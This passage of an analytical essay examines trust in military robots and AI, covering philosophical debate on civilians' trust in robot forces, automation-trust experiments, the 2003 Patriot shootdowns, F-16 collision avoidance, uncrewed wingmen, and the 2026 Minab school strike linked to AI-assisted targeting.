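Simpson distinguishes predictive trust from normative trust. The family trusts a patrol predictively if it merely expects the patrol to come past at dawn. It trusts the patrol normatively if it relies on the soldiers to take the family into account when they decide what to do. The soldiers know that the family is counting on them, which gives them a reason to behave accordingly. If they let the family down, it will feel betrayed. Simpson regards predictive trust as mere reliance, which is close to the position of Ryan and others who hold that people can rely on machines but not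 trust them.

Predictive trust resembles Roff and Danks's thin trust, but normative trust requires more than thick trust. The family might understand the insurgents' values well enough to predict what they would do in a new situation, and still not trust them, because those values do not include concern for the family's safety.

Simpson's argument runs roughly like this:

1. An army cannot win a counter-insurgency unless civilians trust it normatively.
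2. For that trust to be rational, civilians generally need good evidence that the army's members will act from the right motives, and most commonly this means good character.
3. A robot that only follows rules has no motives and so no good character. It will also sometimes apply its rules with perverse results.
4. So civilians cannot rationally trust a force made up mainly of such robots.
5. A robot that could act from good character would be a being that people could care about and hold responsible. Sending it to die would be no better than sending a soldier.

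Simpson takes good character to require at least a stable disposition to find certain things important and the competence to act sensibly on them. Governments want robots because they put machines at risk instead of people, an advantage philosophers call a moral saving. Simpson concludes that no robot can both offer this saving and win civilians' trust.

Simpson's argument does not cover every use of armed robots. For example, it gives no reason to expect a robot that fires at tanks in an empty desert to fail, because there are no civilians there to win over.

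### Lord's reply on character

C. Lord answered Simpson in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2019. Lord accepts for the sake of argument that winning civilians' trust helps to win these wars, but cites Robert Egnell, who studied operations in Afghanistan and complained that there is very little evidence for this. Lord's main objection is that when civilians trust a force, character is rarely the reason.

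To be sure that a soldier has good character, the family would have to watch him over a long time and in many situations, and know why he behaved well. Armies make his motives harder to judge because they punish soldiers who break the rules. A soldier who treats the family politely may be kind, or may be afraid of punishment. The family can reasonably count on him in either case, but in the second it is relying on his self-interest.

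Simpson suggests in later work that people can rely on others, or on institutions, to vouch for someone's character. Lord replies that the family would then have to decide whether to trust those institutions, and each is likely to vouch for only some aspects of a soldier's conduct. Simpson also accepts that people may assume a stranger is decent when most people are and a mistake would not matter much. Neither condition is likely to hold for foreign soldiers in a war.

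Lord also questions how much "good character" includes. If it means only having some values and acting sensibly on them, engineers could arguably give a robot a short list of values now. If it means sharing the family's values, many foreign soldiers would also lack it, since Egnell describes the coalition's values in Afghanistan as "oceans apart" from those of local people. Simpson needs a definition that soldiers can meet and robots cannot. He could perhaps say that a decent foreign soldier, whatever else he and the family disagree about, understands that they do not want their children killed, while the robot only has a rule about it. But then the family would have to believe that this understanding makes soldiers safer to live beside, which would be hard if the robot killed fewer children.

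Good character also does not always lead a person to do what others expect. If villagers count on a patrol to shoot insurgents on sight, a soldier with scruples may try to capture them instead. But this happens only when civilians want something a decent person would refuse to do.

Instead of character, Lord offers a less demanding basis for normative trust, from the philosopher Zac Cogley. A person may trust another because of their roles towards each other. A customer can trust a regular mechanic to fix a car without knowing whether he is a good man. The mechanic has taken on the job and knows that the customer is counting on him, and the customer can feel betrayed if he does it badly. Similarly, the family could trust a patrol because the army has undertaken to protect the village.

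This works well for soldiers but is harder to apply to robots, as Lord recognises, because a robot does not undertake to do anything and people do not usually feel betrayed by equipment. Lord says that this may change as robots become more capable, and cites evidence that people already respond socially to simple machines. Users of ELIZA, an early computer program that mostly rephrased what they typed, believed that it understood them, and its creator's secretary confided in it.

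Such cases show that people can trust a machine without good reason, while Simpson asks whether they can trust it rationally. This leaves a gap in his argument, because an army that wants civilians' cooperation needs their trust, whether or not it is rational. Simpson could reply that irrational trust is fragile and will probably collapse the first time a robot shoots someone's son. Lord similarly concedes that civilians who have seen no failures may trust a robot reasonably on the evidence they have, even though a failure would be terrible and trusting it would be unwise.

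Lord also disputes the claim that a trustworthy robot would matter as much as a soldier. A robot might need only a limited capacity for loyalty within one role. If moral status comes in degrees, a being with a limited capacity to value things would have less of it than a person. Wood's suggestion about separating software from vehicles supports another objection. If the army kept an up-to-date copy of the guard robot's software, destroying its body might not be like killing a soldier, even if the robot did matter morally.

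Suppose the family saw who buried the mines, and the army needs them to say who it was. If the robot reliably ignores people who stay in their own yard, predictive trust is enough for the family to go on hanging out the washing. It isn't enough for them to tell the army what they saw, because the insurgents may come for them afterwards. To take that risk, they need to believe that someone will still take the danger to them into account next month, when the mines are gone and the family is no longer useful to the army.

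A robot cannot give the family grounds for that belief, but an officer can, and perhaps so can an army that has kept such promises before. On Lord's account, then, the family would place its normative trust in the army and rely on the robot as the army's equipment. Most real forces would include some people who could make and keep such promises, but Simpson and Lord are both discussing forces with too few people to build that trust.

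### What sending machines tells civilians

Simpson's other argument is that the absence of risk to soldiers, which makes robots attractive, may also make the government that sends them harder to trust. A government that sends soldiers risks their lives, which shows that it takes the war seriously and makes the war harder to abandon. A government that sends only robots loses little if it leaves, so civilians may conclude that it will not stay and refuse to take risks for it.

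Lord offers several replies. If robots came to look and behave like human soldiers, civilians could not tell the difference and would receive the same signal. Civilians might also take robots as a sign that the army will stay, because a government that loses no soldiers faces less pressure at home to withdraw. If robots did some parts of the job better than soldiers, civilians might resent a government that kept the robots at home. Lord concludes that the signal depends on circumstances such as what civilians believe about robots and how the government has treated those civilians before.

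An example shows when each side is right. Suppose a committed state would accept a loss of up to 10 points to fight the war to the end, and an uncommitted one would accept up to 3. Sending soldiers means losing 5 points, mostly in lives, and sending robots means losing 1.

| | Committed state (accepts up to 10) | Uncommitted state (accepts up to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Only soldiers are available (loss of 5) | Sends them | Stays at home |
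| Robots are available (loss of 1) | Sends robots or soldiers | Sends robots |
| Robots are in place and the loss rises by 4 | Stays | Leaves |

If only soldiers are available, the family can infer from their arrival that the state is committed. If robots are available and both committed and uncommitted states send them, the family can infer nothing about commitment from their arrival. Simpson claims that sending robots shows weak commitment, but in this case it only removes a sign of commitment. His claim holds if committed states still send soldiers to set themselves apart, so that only uncommitted states send robots. Committed states might do this if victory depended on civilians' trust.

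The example also supports Lord's point about staying. The uncommitted state would never have sent soldiers, but it will keep robots in the village as long as the loss remains at 1. A family that cares only whether the army will be there next winter may prefer robots from an uncommitted state to no army at all. But if the war becomes harder in some other way, perhaps by straining the state's finances or alliances, the total rises to 5 and the uncommitted state leaves. The family cannot tell beforehand whether the state is committed.

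Simpson and Lord are both guessing how civilians would interpret a robot force, and Lord says only empirical research could settle the question. Researchers could ask people who have lived through a counter-insurgency what they would infer from a robot force, though their answers might change once the robots arrived.

Simpson welcomes his conclusion because governments that must risk their own soldiers will start a war only as a last resort. That benefit depends on governments believing him. A government that expects robots to win civilians over may start the war anyway, and would find out that he was right only after sending the robots into villages.

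His arguments still give such a government a reason to send people as well as machines. Civilians who risk their lives to help an army need someone they can hold to its promises, and a mainly robotic force has few such people. Such a force also lacks one of the clearest signs that the state will keep those promises when doing so becomes difficult.

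## Too much trust and too little: experiments and military service

The mine-searching robot may deserve a soldier's trust in the morning but not in the afternoon if it rains in between. Suppose it finds 99 per cent of mines in dry ground but only 80 per cent in wet ground. A soldier who trusts it equally in all weather will sometimes be wrong about it, even if her overall opinion of it is sensible.

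### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Over-trust exceeds the machine's capability, and under-trust, which they call distrust, falls short of it. They define resolution as how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is poor if the machine gets much worse and the person's trust hardly changes.

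Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular part of a machine, or to a particular time and situation, rather than to the machine in general. A soldier with high functional specificity might trust the robot's detector but not its driving. A soldier with high temporal specificity would trust the robot less as soon as it started raining.

In the following example, the detection rate a soldier expects from the robot represents the soldier's trust. This leaves out the other parts of trust but lets us compare it directly with what the robot can do. As before, one road in ten is mined, each mined road holds one mine, and the robot never raises a false alarm. The section should walk down the road only if the chance that the road is clear is at least 0.99.

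| | Dry ground | Wet ground | Response when the robot reports "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's real detection rate | 99% | 80% | Should walk if dry, refuse if wet |
| Private's expectation | 97% | 97% | Walks on both |
| Sergeant's expectation | 90% | 88% | Refuses both |
| Corporal's expectation | 99% | 80% | Walks if dry, refuses if wet |

At the real rates, when the robot reports that a road is clear, the chance that it is clear is about 0.999 if the road is dry and 0.978 if it is wet. Only the corporal gets both decisions right.

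The private's trust has no resolution, since it is the same in both conditions. The sergeant lowers his expectation when it rains, but only by 2 points, while the robot's performance falls by 19. He under-trusts the robot on dry ground and over-trusts it on wet ground. His over-trust does no harm here, because his expectation of 88 per cent is still too low for him to go onto the road.

The private may have taken his figure from an accurate report. If nine roads in ten are dry, the robot finds 97.1 per cent of mines overall, so he is almost exactly right on average. Out of 1,000 roads, 90 dry roads and 10 wet ones would hold a mine. The robot would miss about one mine on the dry roads and two on the wet roads, so about two-thirds of the missed mines would be on the wet tenth of the roads. In a month when every road was wet, the robot would miss one mine in five, but the private would still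 expect it to miss about one in 33.

### Misuse and disuse

The automation researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley popularised the terms misuse and disuse in 1997. As Lee and See explain them, misuse covers failures in which people unknowingly violate an assumption the machine depends on, and so rely on it when they should not. The private misuses the robot by relying on it on a wet road, because its 97 per cent average applies to mostly dry ground. Disuse means rejecting a capable machine, as the sergeant does on a dry road.

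Lee and See give one example from industry of too much trust and one of too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted its autopilot and did not take over while it flew them into a crash. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

A bad result does not prove misuse. Even on dry ground, about one in 900 roads that the robot reports clear has a mine. If the corporal steps on that mine, her trust was still well calibrated and her decision was right on the evidence she had. The private, meanwhile, may misuse the robot by following it up wet roads for weeks and come to no harm.

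Chiou and Lee object to calibration on the grounds that people can often influence what a machine does. Their objection matters less for the experiments and accidents below, in which people mostly could not influence the machine's output.

### Pasteurising imaginary orange juice

John Lee and Neville Moray published two influential experiments on trust in automation, in 1992 and 1994. Participants controlled a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice, with two pumps and a heater that they could each run by hand or leave on automatic. The researchers introduced faults and asked participants to rate their trust as they went along.

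In the first study, trust fell when a fault appeared and recovered only gradually over later runs. In the second, participants also rated their confidence in their own manual control. They generally used the automatic controllers when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and took manual control otherwise. A statistical model that combined the two ratings with each person's bias accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much people used the three controllers.

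That is much more than the 18 per cent in the fact-checking study described earlier, but the comparison favours Lee and Moray's model. Their model used data from the same people over many runs and allowed for each person's habits, whereas the fact-checking figure came from a single questionnaire score.

The result also means that a person can misuse a machine even when their trust in it matches its reliability. Suppose a soldier finds 95 per cent of mines with a hand-held detector but believes she finds only 70. She knows that the robot finds 80 per cent in wet ground, so she assigns it the wet road. Teaching her about the robot's weaknesses would not correct her mistake, because she has misjudged her own ability.

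Nobody could get hurt in the simulated juice plant, and the losses appeared only on a screen. The participants were hardly vulnerable by the standard that Greenberg and Marble apply to laboratory games. The studies are good evidence that people adjust their use of a machine to its faults and to their own skill, but weaker evidence of how they would do so with their lives at stake.

People who are generally ready to trust machines do not necessarily over-trust them. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to identify people prone to complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, these people noticed 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for the others. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say the idea needs further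 study. An army that kept trusting recruits away from robots might therefore exclude people who are better at judging how far to trust them.

### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, tried to make people feel they were in danger. Each of 26 participants followed a guide robot to a meeting room. For half, the robot went straight there. For the other half, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the participants were busy in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot stood outside, pointing to an exit the participants had not used before. They could also have left the way they came in, which had exit signs.

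All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it lose its way a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up trials, the experimenter told five people that the robot had broken down, and all five still followed it in the emergency. For six others, the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Two tried to go in, two stayed beside the robot until the experimenter fetched them, and two left the way they had come in.

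In earlier experiments by members of the same team, people steered through a virtual building on a computer, and a robot's mistakes made them less willing to follow it. Smoke and an alarm may leave people less time to remember what the robot did before. People may also have thought, without evidence, that a robot labelled as an emergency guide would be better at emergencies than at finding meeting rooms. That would be a form of functional specificity.

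The first 26 participants were not clearly wrong to follow the robot, since it pointed to a real exit. The dark room is better evidence of over-trust, but only six people faced it. The participants also knew they were in a university experiment, so some may have trusted the university not to let a robot lead them into a fire, rather than trusting the robot itself.

About four in five of the 26 said following the robot meant they trusted it. By their own account, the others relied on it without trusting it. There was no fire, but participants who believed the alarm thought they had something at stake. Since trust depends on perceived vulnerability, the deception probably made this a better test of trust than the juice plant, though not as good as a real fire.

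People can also abandon a machine too quickly after seeing it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose whether a small cash bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

The two studies are compatible because their conditions differed. The forecasters could calmly compare the records of two options, while the people in the smoke had a few seconds and one robot that seemed to be going the right way. A section of soldiers might follow a faulty robot under mortar fire, then refuse to use a good one the next morning because they have had time to talk about its last mistake.

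### What many experiments show together

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) collected 29 studies for *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* and pooled the results of the 21 that met the criteria for one of their two analyses. In the correlational studies, the measured factors had an average correlation of 0.26 with trust, which amounts to about 7 per cent of the variation. In the experiments, the average effect was 0.71 standard deviations, which means that the average person in the condition that raised trust trusted the robot more than about three-quarters of the people in the other condition did. The robot's performance had the largest influence, and there was little evidence that characteristics of the person affected trust.

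Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, later analysed 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and other algorithms, and found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the setting all predicted trust. The AI's reliability was one predictor and how human it seemed was another, so some factors that raise trust have no bearing on how well a system works. If a manufacturer gave the mine-searching robot a face, soldiers might trust it more in wet ground, even though it would still miss one mine in five there.

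Both analyses are about the amount of trust, but more trust is an improvement only for people who have too little. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), is closer to the question of calibration because it measured results. It pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

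If people knew when the AI was right, a person and an AI together would outperform either alone. If people knew only which was better overall and always relied on that one, the combination would at least match it. The combination's failure to do so suggests poor resolution, disuse of good advice, misuse of bad advice, or some mixture.

Participants in these experiments usually risk at most a small bonus, and many judge pictures, videos or written cases. A soldier who could lose his legs might check a machine's advice more carefully, but he might also be more frightened and have less time. It is therefore hard to say whether the laboratory results overstate or understate how readily soldiers would accept a machine's advice.

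### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft. A Patriot battery tracks objects with radar and classifies them with software, and it can fire automatically or wait for its crew to approve.

On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's electronic identification signal was not working. The battery's crew had no working data link to their headquarters, had about a minute to decide, and believed the missile was heading towards them. The inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general rather than spotting false alarms. It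 also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft changed course.

The airmen depended on the battery and on their own identification equipment to keep the battery from firing on them. They had chosen to fly, as far as serving officers can choose, but they had no control over the decision on the ground. The battery's crew depended on the software to identify what was approaching. They could have held fire, but they might have died if the alarm had been real. They were vulnerable both to false alarms and to missed threats.

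On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. A commander ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. The crew were relying on the machine both to identify a missile correctly and to wait for a decision before firing. Someone whose trust had good functional specificity would have considered separately whether to trust the machine with each task.

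A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had in mind. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in about a month, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

These figures show how a very reliable system can still be dangerous. If two friendly flights in 41,000 lead to a mistaken engagement, the system has handled 99.995 per cent of flights without one. But with only nine real missiles, two of the eleven engagements were mistakes, or 18 per cent. The system rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile, but crews needed to know how often an alarm was false, which depended on how many missiles the enemy was firing. If Iraq was firing no anti-radiation missiles, every alarm of that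 kind was false.

The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would help only if they had some independent way to tell an aircraft from a missile. In the Tornado case, a crew with the same screen, the same sixty seconds and no link to headquarters might have approved the same shot.

Treating the Tornado case as over-trust is therefore too simple. The army had trained people to trust the system, and the crew may well have trusted it too much. But they were also short of time, cut off from headquarters, and acting under rules that allowed them to fire in self-defence. Even a crew who thoroughly doubted the software might have fired, because the danger of ignoring a real missile was too great.

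### Collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service with the US Air Force in 2014, takes control from pilots who are about to fly into the ground. Pilots get into this danger when they concentrate on something else, lose their sense of direction, or pass out in a hard turn. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and gives control back.

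In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn over Arizona and his aircraft dived towards the desert. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but he could not hear. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and he regained consciousness as it climbed. By the early 2020s, the system's developers credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

An unconscious pilot depends completely on the system, as he chose to when he took off with it switched on. This fits Mayer's definition of trust well, because the pilot accepts being vulnerable to something he cannot monitor or control when he needs it.

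Leaving the system on can also be dangerous. Pilots often fly low on purpose, and a sudden climb could spoil an attack, expose the aircraft to enemy fire, or put it in the path of another aircraft. The designers therefore made doing no harm their first priority, staying out of the pilot's way their second, and avoiding the ground their third.

Suppose pilots make 100,000 low passes, 10 of which would end in a crash. A system that intervened in every dangerous pass but also in 1 per cent of the safe ones would make about 1,000 needless climbs to save 10 pilots. Many pilots would probably switch it off, and the next one to pass out would die. If it intervened in only 0.01 per cent of safe passes, it would make about 10 needless climbs. A system that waits until the last moment may save a slightly smaller share of the pilots who have it on, but more pilots in total because more of them leave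 it on.

Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a study of the system. Pilots generally trusted it, and trusted it more after hearing of the lives it had saved, but they kept a healthy scepticism. They tended to blame its faults on hardware. Pilots whose aircraft it had taken over did not report damage to their reputations, which the researchers had not expected. This matters because a pilot who feared ridicule might have turned the system off.

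The researchers also found a possible source of misuse. The pilot's display gives a cue as the aircraft approaches the point at which the system will act, and pilots might use this cue to judge how low they can safely go, even though the system is meant as a last resort.

Unlike the participants in the laboratory studies, these pilots had their lives at stake. But they were not randomly assigned to fly with or without the system, so the interviews cannot show exactly what caused their trust. The interviews describe a machine that people trust for one narrow job and can judge by its results, which makes trust much easier to calibrate than it was for the Patriot crews.

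### Uncrewed wingmen in late 2026

The US Air Force is now preparing its fighter pilots to work with machines that are much harder to judge. These uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, will fly and fight alongside crewed ones. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the Air Force has ordered two designs into production, expects the first to enter service around the end of the decade, and wants at least 500 by 2032. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, describes a flight in which a pilot acted as a "quarterback" and gave high-level directives to one of the uncrewed jets.

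The pilot will depend on the drones to keep out of the way, find the right targets, and attack only what they should. The drones will depend on the pilot for instructions. Commanders will decide which missions include drones, so pilots will have little choice about whether to work with them. Pilots will make smaller decisions, such as whether to send a drone ahead, check what it reports, or call it back.

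Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, wants pilots to gain the necessary experience in simulations and exercises. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he told a meeting (Stassis 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). In September 2026 the Air Force was also planning to use its fighter drones in a large exercise for the first time. Exercise Emerald Flag would test how they work with crewed aircraft (Trevithick 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*).

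Simulation lets pilots see many more failures than they could safely see in flight. It could teach them that a drone identifies targets well against open sea but badly over a town, so that they trust it more in the first setting than in the second. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, likes simulation because the trial and error happens before anyone's "flesh and blood" is on the line.

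However, a simulated drone can fail only in ways that someone has programmed. Detecting rare failures also takes a great many trials. If pilots flew 300 simulated missions without a collision, the real rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent per mission. At that rate, 500 drones flying one mission each would have about five collisions. A pilot in a simulator also has nothing to lose if a drone turns into her path, so she may accept a formation that she would refuse in the air. Exercises with real aircraft at least put her in some danger.

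Cropsey worries most that pilots will have more information than they can use. He told a conference in December 2026 that operators already face a "massive cognitive load" and that connecting the drones risks "drowning people in the data". The Air Force has not said clearly how many drones one pilot will control, but Trevithick notes that earlier proposals ranged from three to eight.

The difference matters. Suppose each drone sends a message every 20 seconds, and the pilot needs 5 seconds to check it. With three drones, checking takes 15 of every 20 seconds, which leaves little time to fly. With eight, the messages sent in 20 seconds would take 40 seconds to check. Even if the pilot did nothing else, she would have to leave at least half of them unchecked, however little she trusted the drones.

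Cropsey wants to solve this by making the pilot's decisions simple and intuitive. A display could, for example, show one recommended target instead of twenty sensor readings. The pilot could then keep up, but she would be relying on the software to choose the target and leave out the rest. If the display also left out signs that the software was unsure, she would not know to trust it less when it was likely to be wrong.

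The overload also depends on what the drones may do without the pilot's approval. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. A drone that needs approval for every turn will send the pilot too many requests, and she may begin to approve them without reading them. A drone with wide permissions will send fewer requests, but she will depend on it for more. It would make sense to let the drones choose their own routes, where mistakes are usually easy to correct, and to save the pilot's attention for decisions about whether to fire.

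### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other reports give higher totals. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved.

The dispute concerns the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes it as a software platform that draws on many data feeds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports officials as saying that the Pentagon used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. In this role it supports human decisions, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Officers depended on the system and the intelligence records behind it to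 know what stood at each place, and the children depended on the officers without having any choice.

According to O'Connor's summary, press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) says a Pentagon investigation similarly concluded that old intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

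The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that military leaders had held off ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, said the investigation had been almost finished for months.

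The most detailed account of the intelligence does not fit a simple story of over-trust in AI. In *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Chinese report based on CNN's, Yuan (2026) says the intended target was a Revolutionary Guard base next to the school. Satellite images from 2013 showed the base and the school on one site, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Two military databases carried warnings that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior officers were pressing for targets, analysts updated the most urgent ones first, and commanders disregarded the warnings.

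If this is right, the officers relied on an old record despite a machine's warning. They trusted the record too much or the warning too little, or they doubted the record but went ahead because of the schedule. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, likewise traces the problem to a record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. Software that combined the data perfectly would still have passed on that mistake. The software might also have hidden the warning or made an old record look new, but this could be confirmed or ruled out only by checking the system's logs.

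### Telling over-trust from forced reliance

An officer who approves a bad target after thirty seconds may believe that the software is nearly always right, or she may think it unreliable but have forty more targets to approve before midnight. An observer cannot tell which from the approval alone.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That pace does not settle the question either, because staff may have prepared many of the targets weeks earlier, and many people can work at once. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says that operators have very little time to review each target. An investigator would need to know how long the reviewer had to check the school as a target, and what the reviewer could see on the screen.

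Records from before the strike would be the best evidence of what people believed. If analysts wrote that the list was full of old entries, that would suggest they relied on it under pressure, whereas writing that the software had already checked everything would suggest over-trust. Interviews afterwards are less useful, since anyone involved in killing 120 children has a strong reason to say there was no time.

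An experiment could distinguish over-trust from lack of time by changing how long staff have to check each recommendation. Suppose staff in an exercise thoroughly check 20 per cent of recommendations when they have two minutes for each. If they check 90 per cent when they have twenty minutes, lack of time was the main obstacle. If they check only 25 per cent, the main obstacle was something else, quite possibly over-trust. The organisers could also plant a few targets with obviously outdated images. Staff who approved those targets despite having enough time, permission to object and a clear view of the date would be over-trusting something.

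That something need not be the AI. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI could speed up the same kind of error. Organisers could test this by giving some staff the same recommendations under a human analyst's name. If those staff approved just as many of the outdated targets, the problem would be how they check targets in general.

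When staff act under orders, investigators need a different test for over-trust. They could ask what happened to the last officer who delayed a strike to get a newer photograph. If she lost her post, her colleagues' silence is poor evidence that they trusted the target list. Staff who could object freely, and did object to other targets that day, are more likely to have trusted the list too much.

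The two explanations can also be true of different people in the same headquarters. A general who believes that the software has made careful checking unnecessary may order a pace at which nobody can check. He over-trusts the system, and his staff rely on it because he has left them no alternative. Parasuraman and Riley had a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate work without regard for how this affects the people who do it. An inquiry that interviewed only the staff would find that they had no time to check, and might never ask why the general thought checking was unnecessary.
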